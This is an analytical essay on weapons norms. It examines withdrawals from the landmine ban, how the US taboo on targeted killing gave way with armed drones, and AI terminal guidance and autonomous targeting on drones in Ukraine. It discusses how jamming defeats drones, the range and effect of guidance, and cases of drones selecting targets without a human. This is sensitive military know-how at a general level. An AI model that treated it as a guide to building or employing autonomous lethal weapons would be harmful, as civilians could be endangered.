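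The cluster munitions convention held its third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) had urged members to condemn production and transfers by other countries as well as use. A Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) said that the conference strongly condemned any use by any party under any circumstances. The convention's new five-year action plan goes further than earlier ones on climate and the environment, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). These developments don't obviously give a government worried about its security a reason to stay in the convention.

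### Whether the stigma survived the threat

The stigma may have held only while the threat was low. Or it may have held for nearly all members, and a few states next to Russia left because their position was exceptional. By a simple count, the second explanation looks much better, since only five of 166 members left the mine treaty.

That count includes a great many countries with no occasion to use mines. The ban has mostly failed among the members for which the threat rose most. Seven countries that joined it share a land border with Russia and have had reason to fear Russia since 2022. Five have left, Ukraine has declared a suspension, and only Norway remains a full member. Norway may have less need of mines because its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north.

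The cluster munitions convention looks sturdier partly because four of these countries, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, never joined it and so could not withdraw.

Some members elsewhere have had reason to use mines. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that armed groups laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. The governments fighting these groups don't appear to have laid mines in response. This supports the second reading, though an army that has to patrol the countryside gains less from mines than the insurgents hiding in it. Thailand has accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denies it, which suggests that it expects other governments to condemn mine use.

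The way the five governments left the mine ban is evidence against a taboo. They were at peace and the mines had not improved, but their view of Russia had changed. They recommended withdrawal openly, and three of them are preparing to manufacture mines. Governments that still held the rule sacred would probably have been more reluctant to break it. The five did give notice and wait out the six months instead of secretly building stocks, and none of them has been reported using a mine. But none has been invaded, so their restraint in use is untested.

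The tradition account explains the departures better than what followed. If each exit makes the next one easier, other worried governments should have left too, but none has since the five gave notice, and Lebanon joined despite its own recent wars. It may be too early to tell. The five also announced their plans within weeks of each other, which spread the blame and perhaps left few other governments with both a desire to leave and an excuse for doing so.

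A defender of the utility account can say that governments gave up mines when mines seemed useless and wanted them back when they seemed useful. Whether they are useful is still disputed. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, by Tollefsen and Evans of the ICRC, argues that new technology has made these mines much less relevant. Drones could make mines less useful by killing advancing infantry directly, or more useful by keeping minefields under constant watch, which Blagden thought armies often couldn't manage. The five governments didn't have to settle this before leaving the treaty, since they thought mines might help and Russia was close.

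The first reading therefore seems closer to the truth for mines, though the ban still constrains most governments that aren't afraid of an invasion. Campaigners won over doubtful governments partly by arguing that mines did little for an army, and that argument became less convincing when some of those governments began to expect a war. Opponents of autonomous weapons, who have borrowed much of the landmine campaign's method, run a similar risk when they base their case on the errors these weapons currently make.

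## Armed drones and targeted killing: a stigma that weakened

Targeted killing shows better than the mine ban what happens to a stigma when a great power breaks it and thinks it gained by doing so, since none of the five states that left the ban is a great power. The United States condemned targeted killing in the summer of 2001, but in 2010 it carried out 128 drone strikes.

Banka and Quinn (2018), in *Killing Norms Softly*, define targeted killing as the deliberate killing of an identified person whom officials chose in advance, without any independent judicial process. Any weapon can be used, and drones became the usual one, but the stigma was on the killing rather than the aircraft.

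### A ban without a definition

A norm against assassinating foreign leaders had emerged by the seventeenth century, according to *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Duroy and Trenta, 2026). States broke it in secret, as the United States did when it repeatedly tried to kill Fidel Castro. In the 1970s the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, condemned such plots as immoral and likely to backfire, and it wanted Congress to ban assassination by law. President Ford instead banned it in February 1976 by executive order, which a later president could change without telling anyone. The order did not define assassination, and neither does international law, as the Lieber Institute's *State Practice in Assassination* points out.

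The ban nevertheless held officials back for 25 years. In 1984 Oliver North, a White House aide, proposed paying Lebanese teams to kill militants who had bombed American buildings. The CIA's top lawyer thought the killings would count as self-defence, but the agency's leaders remembered the Church scandal and objected. President Reagan approved the plan, then dropped it after a prospective contractor set off an unauthorised car bomb that killed 80 people. He later called such killing a "game that America couldn't and didn't play", though doubts about whether the plan would work were also a major reason for dropping it.

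In the late 1990s, any American taboo on targeted killing seems to have applied more to spies than to the armed forces. After the bombing of two American embassies in 1998, President Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. One senior officer later said he would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden. But the government was evidently willing to kill him by other means. When a CIA drone spotted bin Laden in 1999, he escaped because the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike.

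Richard Clarke, Clinton's counterterrorism chief, recalled a more practical worry. Officials did not want to create a hit list that would become permanent and to which they could keep adding names. They feared setting a precedent for their own successors rather than for foreign governments.

### What Washington told Israel

Before September 2001, only Israel had a regular programme of targeted killing. According to Eisenstadt's *'Preemptive Targeted Killings' As a Counterterror Tool* (2001), by late August of that year its forces had killed more than three dozen Palestinians whom Israel accused of planning or carrying out attacks. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem documented 17 such killings that summer (MERIP's *Israel, the US and Targeted Killings* (2003)).

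The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, said Israel's policy of targeted killing violated international law (UN News' *Annan calls on Israel to halt policy of 'targeted assassinations'*). A US State Department spokesman said the policy was "not right", and that Washington had told Israel so in public and in private (Al Bawaba's *US Reiterates Opposition to 'Targeted Killings' by Israel* (2001)). The American ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, said on Israeli television, "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that."

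Even after the attacks of 11 September, the State Department again objected when Israel resumed its targeted killings that autumn, according to JTA's *U.S. Govt Called Hypocritical for Blasting Israel's War on Terror*. By then President Bush had probably given the CIA secret permission to kill members of al-Qaeda.

### From one strike in Yemen to several hundred

On 3 November 2002 an American drone in Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a senior al-Qaeda member, and five other people. It was the first targeted strike outside a conventional battlefield. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, praised the strike on CNN. This angered Yemen's government, because the two countries had agreed that Yemen would claim responsibility. For almost a decade afterwards, no senior American official discussed a targeted killing on the record.

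The next such strike came in Pakistan in the summer of 2004. By one account, the Bush administration authorised nine strikes before its final year and 36 in that year. The research group New America put Bush's total at 48 strikes and 399 to 540 deaths.

President Obama authorised more strikes in his first year than Bush had in eight years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen over Obama's two terms. New America estimated that 353 strikes in Pakistan killed between 1,934 and 3,094 people, including 129 to 162 civilians, which would make civilians about 4 to 8 percent of the dead.

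These figures, all taken from Banka and Quinn, are rough. Reporters could seldom reach the places where the missiles landed, and the counts include "signature strikes", in which operators attacked people because of how they behaved, without knowing who they were. The government published its own numbers only in July 2016, and they were much lower than those of outside groups.

### How the restraint gave way

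Drones made targeted killing more attractive by removing much of the risk. Earlier presidents had worried that a plot would fail or get Americans killed, but a drone has no crew to lose. Goxho (2026) describes the wider appeal of remote warfare as intervention without the political damage caused by soldiers' deaths. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, adds that people also expected drones to be precise. That expectation persisted despite some bad mistakes. Three days after Obama took office, a strike hit the wrong target. The programme continued after a tense argument about how the CIA vetted its targets.

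However, officials first decided to break the rule because the attacks of 11 September changed what they thought they were allowed to do. Drones then made it easy to break the rule often. A week before the attacks, George Tenet, the CIA director, had said it would be "a terrible mistake" for his agency to fire weapons from drones. Within days of the attacks, Bush's team approved a worldwide campaign against al-Qaeda, although no armed drone had yet killed anyone. The government also told special forces and contractors to prepare for such missions.

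Officials also argued that targeted killing was not assassination. A congressman proposed repealing the parts of the assassination ban that protected terrorist leaders, but the proposal failed, and the administration preferred to keep the ban and narrow its meaning. Congress had authorised force against those behind the attacks, so lawyers could treat al-Qaeda members as enemy combatants and killing them as self-defence. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, remembered the reasoning as "it's not an assassination, it's war". Another official, speaking anonymously, called the exemption "a legal fabrication to save face".

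Self-defence normally requires an imminent threat, so the lawyers also broadened the meaning of "imminent". An Obama-era Justice Department memo said that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that no government agreed with the American legal case except Afghanistan's and perhaps Israel's. The new vocabulary spread anyway. Trenta and Avramov note that legal scholars have often worked to distinguish "targeted killing" from assassination. Officials in Vietnam had similarly preferred the term "weed killers".

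Repetition then made the practice ordinary. Banka and Quinn think partial secrecy, which they call "quasi-secrecy", helped. The government first changed its policy in secret. When the press reported the strikes, officials refused to confirm them, and later they leaked flattering details while the programme stayed classified. They admitted the programme existed only when it was no longer news. In September 2011 someone asked John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, whether the CIA had a drone programme. He began his answer "If the agency did have such a program", and the audience laughed. The following April he openly acknowledged the strikes.

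By then most Americans supported Obama's policy, with 83 percent in favour in a 2012 *Washington Post* poll and 65 percent in a Gallup poll a year later. Banka and Quinn say that neither administration necessarily planned this, and their evidence doesn't show that secrecy produced the support. Americans might well have approved of an open programme in 2002. Lushenko's experiments offer slight, indirect evidence that secrecy may have increased support. Support for strikes was highest among respondents who had not been given details such as the target's sex or skin colour, perhaps because people find it easier to accept the killing of someone they know nothing about.

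### Norms without a debate

All of this happened without anyone having to win a public argument, which is the point Bode and Huelss (2018) make in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*. Most research looks for the origin of norms in campaigns and conferences, but Bode and Huelss look at how armed forces develop, test and use a weapon.

They distinguish fundamental norms, such as human rights, from procedural norms, which define how to work properly inside an organisation. Armies, for example, value efficiency, obedience and the survival of their own troops. Procedures are supposed only to carry out the fundamental norms, but in practice they can determine what those norms mean. Under Obama, more than a hundred security officials helped vet names for the kill list. Following this careful procedure could make a killing feel proper to the people involved,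 but it doesn't settle whether the government may kill people far from any battlefield. The list had also become the permanent institution that Clarke's colleagues feared.

Bode and Huelss expect the same shift with autonomous weapons, where people come to see what is useful as appropriate. March and Olsen described this shift in politics generally. Once one army has autonomous weapons and seems to benefit, others will feel pressure to follow, perhaps before diplomats have agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

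The theory fits the drone programme well, though Bode and Huelss use the programme to illustrate it rather than test it. But the theory understates how much people argued about the strikes. Government lawyers debated them in private, and three American newspapers published about 120 articles touching on their legality in the year to July 2012, though these arguments came late and changed little.

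Elliot Ackerman, a CIA officer in the Obama years, wrote that most of his colleagues felt they were violating the assassination ban, even though official lawyers had approved the targeted killings. They carried on anyway. If a practice can become normal while many of those carrying it out still think it breaks the rules, frequent use is poor evidence that a stigma has gone.

### Armed drones in other hands

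In 2022, 26 states had large, reusable armed drones, and 11 had used them to strike across a border, according to *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The group's count had reached 48 by March 2025 (*Armed Drone Proliferation*, 2025). Its latest list, *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), includes 54 states, but three are doubtful because Jordan has reportedly retired its drones and foreigners may be operating the ones in Libya and Somalia.

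The list leaves out the cheap one-way drones that both sides use in Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre gives a much higher figure of 118 states with armed drones, presumably because it uses a looser definition.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that China and Turkey have sold armed drones widely, while the United States has rarely exported them. Turkey alone has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the beginning of 2021.

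Armed drones have spread further than targeted killing has. Some of the new owners use them for targeted killing, much as the United States did. The Democratic Republic of the Congo killed the spokesman of the M23 rebel group in February 2026, and Morocco killed a commander of the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, that June. Others mostly use drones as ordinary bombers. A Nigerian strike during a religious festival in December 2023 killed at least 85 civilians. Drone Wars UK finds no sign that China, a major producer, has used its armed drones in a conflict.

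There is less evidence than one might expect that other governments copied the American example. Duroy and Trenta argue that weak protests allowed American and Israeli legal arguments to become a precedent. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* describes several states using self-defence to justify killing individuals abroad. An Israeli think tank, the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, has contrasted Washington's criticism in 2001 with a 2012 speech in which the attorney general, Eric Holder, defended the American strikes. But a government that bombs rebels on its own territory has little need for an American precedent. Drones also spread fastest about twenty years after the first American strikes, when Turkey began exporting them in large numbers, so supply probably mattered more than legal arguments.

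### Whether the norm collapsed or changed shape

One can also read this history as evidence that the norm against assassination narrowed but survived. Obama's officials still called assassination "repugnant" and "unlawful", and they insisted that their own strikes did not qualify as assassination. The American Civil Liberties Union sued repeatedly to make the government disclose the programme's legal basis. In November 2013 the Senate intelligence committee voted 13 to 2 to make the CIA disclose how many people its strikes had killed or injured, though the full Senate dropped the requirement.

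Rules about civilian harm became stricter, at least on paper. In a May 2013 speech, Obama said a strike required near-certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. Germany debated the ethics and legality of armed drones for years before agreeing to buy them in 2022. This suggests that governments still had to justify strikes outside war zones. As late as 2022, some scholars expected the norm to weaken only for strikes on terrorists and other non-state targets.

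That expectation already looked doubtful. In January 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, and a joint statement by France, Germany and Britain did not mention the killing. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Duroy and Trenta say it was the first time either country had directly killed a sitting head of state. When earlier American governments targeted foreign leaders such as Muammar Gaddafi, they claimed any death would have been an accidental result of a strike in self-defence. This time both governments embraced the killing and talked about Khamenei's record, without offering a credible legal argument.

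Duroy and Trenta do not conclude that the norm has ended, because such killings remain illegal and many states still denounce them. They wrote two days after Khamenei's death, too early to judge how other governments would respond. Still, officials who no longer offer a legal excuse seem to fear condemnation less than those who invented one. New rules are unlikely to make up for the weaker stigma soon. SIPRI (2026) notes that no binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones, and that attackers used them in 2025 to assassinate senior military officers.

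### Which account explains it best

Military usefulness explains most of this. The United States dropped its restraint when it felt threatened and killed far more often once it had a convenient weapon. Other states acquired the weapon when someone offered to sell it. A strict taboo should not have given way within days, whatever individual CIA officers felt in 1998.

Usefulness doesn't explain why the government worked so hard to rename the practice and refused to discuss it. Part of the silence was diplomatic, since Yemen and Pakistan wanted their consent hidden. But giving the killings a different legal description makes sense only if the word "assassination" still carried a stigma, which affected what officials said much more than whom they killed.

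The tradition account correctly predicts that other states will imitate an unpunished breach. It explains less well why most of them took so long, although few had the drones to do so sooner. American officials also seem to have worried very little about the example they were setting for other countries, and drone strikes probably offered gains too often for prudence to restrain officials for long.

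The norm was also fairly weak from the start. The American ban on assassination was 25 years old, did not define the word, and came from a Senate inquiry rather than a mass movement like the one against nuclear testing. Its collapse is weak evidence of what would follow a nuclear attack. Autonomous weapons are more like drones, because the stigma against them is also weak and they too offer the prospect of precise strikes without risk to one's own soldiers. A government that wanted to use them could probably describe them in milder terms, perhaps by pointing to a supervising officer.

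## Battlefield autonomy in Ukraine and the argument over restrictions

The war in Ukraine offers some of the best evidence of how useful autonomy is to an army. Both sides jam radio signals constantly, which is the main reason they have put AI on their drones. American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan met little or no jamming.

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, has studied both sides for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and drone makers. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) uses official documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Many of the people she interviewed build these drones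 or depend on them, so their figures may be optimistic.

Drones of all kinds cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties at the front, according to *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026). The Kyiv Independent (2026) puts the figure at around 80 percent. Ukraine made an estimated 4 million drones and robots in 2025 and is on course to make 5 to 6 million in 2026. At that scale, even a modest improvement in how often a drone hits would mean many more hits.

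### Why a jammed drone misses

The typical attack drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. Jammers drown out the radio link between pilot and drone with noise. CSIS describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose control during the final approach, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings also block the signal, the video can lag by two or three seconds, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Operators told Bondar that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed only about 10 to 15 percent of the time.

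With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target before the drone enters the jammed zone. The software can lock on from about a kilometre away. The drone then flies the last 300 metres without the pilot, which takes about 11 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

### From finding the way to choosing the target

Navigation is the least controversial use of AI on these drones, and one of the most common. Jammers also block or falsify satellite positioning, so drones find their position by comparing camera images of roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes this as part of its long-range strike system. Cruise missiles have navigated by matching terrain for decades, and hardly anyone thinks the practice needs a new rule.

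ZIR, a Ukrainian target recognition kit about the size of a bar of soap, can identify infantry, tanks, artillery and civilian cars. CSIS reports that such software has extended recognition from 300 metres to an average of a kilometre in combat. It mostly helps a pilot who is tired or looking at a poor picture, and the pilot still decides whether to attack. The CSIS paper says the software can see through decoys and camouflage, but also lists camouflage among the things that confuse it. Both are probably true at different times, since each side keeps changing its disguises and retraining its models. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (October 2026) still included dummy targets among the countermeasures it discussed.

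Terminal guidance was rare in 2024. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year and began buying 10,000 enhanced with AI. Bondar estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones they bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025), but it is unclear whether they reached that share. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that guidance spread widely on short-range FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range drones from 2026. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood plane, has a basic form of terminal guidance.

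The Molniya's operator locks on to a target, and the software follows whatever stands out from the background and moves. The software is cheap and robust because it doesn't try to recognize types of objects. But this also means it can't distinguish a tank from a bus, so the operator has to choose the target correctly.

The Hornet is harder to classify. A defence source told the military publisher Janes in early September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of these American-made drones against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Janes says the Hornet's system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, whereas RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, says drones of this kind home in semi-autonomously. Neither description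 makes clear whether a person approves each target. Because so many Hornets are in use, this may be the most important thing outsiders don't know about autonomy in the war.

### Attacks in which no person chose the final target

Weapons that choose their own targets are still rare, but less so than before. In 2025 Bondar said that nobody had deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. By April 2026 she had concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms.

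Her evidence is mostly physical. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems. Those from October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have steered them or called them off, and each carried a computer powerful enough to search for targets. Bondar also mentions civilian casualties. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident database, says V2Us attacked groups of people, including at markets.

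The best-documented attack took place on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones struck a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on Ukrainian experts and officials. The drones were Molniyas without antennas, and none was transmitting. Investigators found small, unencrypted Nvidia computers inside and said they could tell from the code which kinds of target the software had learned to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two of the drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that caused the deaths.

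It is debatable whether this counts as an autonomous weapon. The operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and the software was supposed only to pick out the propane tanks there. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks. The operators had chosen the target and left the software to decide where to hit it, much as people already do with some missiles. According to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports about the V2U, which fits that description better.

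Ukraine has done something similar. The clearest case is a one-off test near Bakhmut, which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed in June 2026, two years after it took place. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays a report in *New Scientist*. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has also said that Ukraine is testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

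Autonomous weapons that target other machines are advancing too. In June 2026 Fedorov, then still minister, announced that an interceptor drone had shot down a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, with 95 percent of the work from launch to impact automated (Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026)). A Shahed carries no crew, so the moral objection to machines killing people hardly applies.

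### How much better guided drones do

The best-known figures come from Bondar's 2025 paper, which reports that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. It also reports that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The second claim adds little to the first, because a crew whose drones hit 12 percent of the time needs about eight (1/0.12) per hit on average, and at 75 percent it needs about 1.3 (1/0.75).

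Manufacturers make similar claims. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its TFL-1 module makes a drone four times more likely to hit, according to Defense One (2026). The module takes over after a person selects the target.

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and the improvement depends heavily on how often a pilot succeeds without guidance. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so a rise to 70 or 80 percent would only multiply their success rate by roughly one and a half to two and a half. "Hit" is also a loose term, since operators expect the drone to strike within a reasonable radius, not necessarily at a tank's weak point. Guidance seems to help weaker pilots most. They can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, which is valuable to an army that keeps losing experienced people.

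Some users were much less impressed at the time. In September 2025 a Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and poor at following a vehicle over uneven ground. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris. Claims about autonomy may also be overstated. The Lancet's maker advertises advanced AI, but Ukrainian specialists who watched a recent strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering.

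The 70 to 80 percent figure therefore probably describes good conditions. Both armies' adoption of guidance since then is better evidence that it works. Russia, which has no stake in Ukrainian manufacturers' claims, fits guidance to the Molniya as standard, and Ukraine has gone from a trial purchase to widespread use in about two years.

Price helps explain the speed. The Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first in its basic form, or $5,000 with better cameras and a satellite link. A Hornet costs less than $10,000 to make, while a Lancet costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the newer Molniyas and 400 Lancets.

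A short calculation gives the most an army should pay for guidance. Suppose a drone costs c and hits with probability p, and a module costing m raises that probability to q. The cost per hit changes from c/p to (c + m)/q, so the module saves money if

m < c(q/p − 1)

If the guidance module raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, it is worth up to four times the price of the drone. For a skilled crew that already hits 40 percent of the time, it is worth slightly less than the price of one drone. The calculation leaves out the pilots' time and the chance that the target escapes after a miss, both of which would make the module more valuable.

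### A cable instead of an algorithm

The same formula gives a smaller result if the alternative is a drone that nobody can jam. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it as it flies, often for many kilometres, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. Both armies struggled with AI guidance in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead, according to the Institute for the Study of War. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimates that 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones now use fibre-optic cable, though these shares are hard to check.

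Fibre-optic control matters for the argument over restrictions because it solves the jamming problem while leaving every decision to a person. The cable adds weight, however, so the drone carries less explosive and can't fly as long. Bondar thinks the Molniya's software gives similar protection without these drawbacks. Still, an army that gave up AI guidance altogether would have a workable substitute at short range.

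It would lose much more at longer range. Drones such as the Hornet hit supply routes 30 to 200 kilometres away, where a cable is impractical. A satellite link can reach that far, but it raises the price and may depend on a foreign company's goodwill. RSIS reports that analysts counted 130 such strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, and Axe thinks they may prove decisive. If so, autonomy is helping most where operators have the fewest other ways to control their drones.

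Autonomy's effect on the war as a whole is harder to judge. Horowitz and colleagues credit drones for much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles over five days in February 2026, but they mean drones in general. Ukraine was also making many more drones, striking Russian radar and jamming sites, and moving its own troops at night, so the territorial gains don't show how much autonomy contributed.

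### The case against tying Ukraine's hands

Many Ukrainians think the war has settled whether to restrict such weapons. The headline of the LB.ua article translates as "It is already impossible to stop the development". *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, asks how a country at war should balance survival and ethics, and an alternative title asks whether ethics is a luxury.

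Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and Bondar describes replacing its soldiers in direct combat as an existential necessity for its armed forces. If Ukraine gave up guidance, many of its drones would start missing again, and its infantry would have to do more of the fighting. Russia would be unlikely to give up guidance too, so a ban would mainly restrict Ukraine. The Russian government proposed a law on AI in March 2026 that explicitly exempts defence, and according to Bondar it kept developing the V2U drone after the drone had caused civilian casualties.

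This argument seems to persuade people outside Ukraine too. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI.

People who argue that abstaining leads to more deaths often point to ground robots, which carry ammunition forward and bring wounded soldiers back. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) counts more than 25,000 such missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and about 112,000 that year so far. The ministry had contracted more than 22,000 robots by then, nearly twice the total for 2025 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions in place of Ukrainian military* (2026)). Ukraine's General Staff credits the robots with reducing personnel casualties by up to 30 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write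 the playbook*.

The figure of "up to 30 percent" may describe only the best units, but robots on the most dangerous roads must be saving some lives. The lives saved so far are mostly an argument for remote control, and poor evidence against restrictions on autonomous weapons. Most of the robots carry supplies. Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000, told Janes that only "a very small number" of its robots fight (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, but an armed robot is autonomous only if software decides when to fire. When Ukraine carried out its first attack without infantry, in December 2024, people steered the robots remotely.

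Both sides have used weapons that choose their own targets too little for anyone to measure a benefit, so the need for them is much less well established than the need for terminal guidance. People who argue from the success of terminal guidance to the necessity of these weapons are assuming what is in dispute.

### What the Red Cross and campaigners reply

The Red Cross and campaign groups repeated their case in November 2026, around the time of a CCW review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest, for example by limiting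 the types of target and where and when the weapons operate.

Most of the autonomous systems that work in Ukraine could remain legal under such rules. A person chooses the target of a Molniya or a drone with TFL-1, an interceptor attacks another machine, and a supply robot doesn't attack at all. The Bakhmut test would be illegal, as would a V2U that hunts for groups of people. Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that diplomacy is stuck in a "ban or bust" mentality, even though governments privately consider many options in between.

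This is a good answer to anyone who treats every restriction as disarmament, but it is less convincing as evidence that restrictions would do Ukraine no military harm. Infantry are among the main targets of the war, and an army short of drone pilots would gain a great deal from a drone that could reliably find enemy soldiers in a trench by itself. The ZIR kit already recognises infantry, and its makers want it to detect and attack targets independently. Ukraine would lose little today from a ban on autonomous attacks on people, largely because the software isn't good enough yet, but it would lose more as the software improves.

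The human role in Ukraine is also less secure than the reply assumes. CSIS found that people still make the decision to engage, but that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so commanders could drop the practice without a change in the law. Inspectors wouldn't learn much from the type of drone, because the Molniya comes in a version whose operator picks the target as well as the version that struck Zaporizhzhia. A missing antenna is more useful evidence because it proves that nobody could have intervened after the link was gone, although a drone with an antenna may also have chosen its own target.

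Campaigners have good reason to worry about errors. Ukrainian investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia attack partly because some of the drones failed to explode. An attack drone normally destroys its own computer, and one that has lost its link can't send back pictures of what it hit, though another drone watching the strike can. Armies therefore have decent evidence of how often they destroy a vehicle they were aiming at, but much worse evidence of how often the software hits the wrong thing. The published success rates give no figure for civilians struck by mistake. Blanchard doubts that the technology alone will be able to tell civilians from soldiers on a complex battlefield, and nothing in the Ukrainian record so far shows that he is wrong.

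Some people would oppose autonomous weapons even with better records and fewer errors. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed".

### How the three accounts fare

The utility account easily explains the spread of terminal guidance. Armies left it largely unused while it was unreliable, bought fiber-optic cable for their drones instead, and adopted it when it improved. But the other two accounts predicted this pattern too.

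The accounts disagree more about weapons that select people as targets, where the evidence is mixed. Bondar's 2025 paper gives immature technology as the main reason full autonomy was absent from the battlefield, which supports the utility account. But it also describes human control as a way to keep critical ethical judgements with people, and a Ukrainian officer could hold both views.

Fedorov's remarks about Crimea fit the stigma account badly, because a minister who thought autonomous weapons shameful would be unlikely to volunteer that Ukraine was testing them. Russia's continued use of the V2U is further evidence that any stigma is weak, at least in Moscow. The two-year delay before the Bakhmut test became public could reflect its organisers' fear of condemnation, but military secrecy explains it equally well.

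Neither side seems to have held back for long out of prudence. According to the manufacturer, Ukraine tried an autonomous attack on people in about 2024, before Russia is known to have fielded the V2U, so Ukraine was not simply answering a Russian breach. There is also no sign that either government held back for fear that the other would learn from it. The abstention model predicts roughly this behavior when the gain recurs daily and one side regards the war as a fight for survival. The case is weaker evidence about countries at peace, which have more to lose from the precedent and are not dealing with jammed drones.

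## Whether stigma can attach to a general-purpose technology

The small computers on drones in Ukraine can keep a drone on a target that a pilot has picked, or pick the target themselves. An army could stop letting the computers pick targets and still keep them and most of their software. Anyone who predicts a stigma on AI weapons therefore has to specify what people would condemn. They would hardly condemn AI as a whole, since hospitals and banks use it too. Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons is a narrow enough use to single out, but most military uses of AI are not.

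### Why AI is hard to condemn

Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so people can't photograph it as they can a gas shell or a mine. It also leaves no characteristic injury, as Rosert and Sauer noted in 2020. Mines tear off legs, but a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a piloted drone. Automatic defences that shoot down incoming missiles have engaged targets without human intervention for decades, and few people object, so a campaign against weapons that choose their own targets has to start by exempting them.

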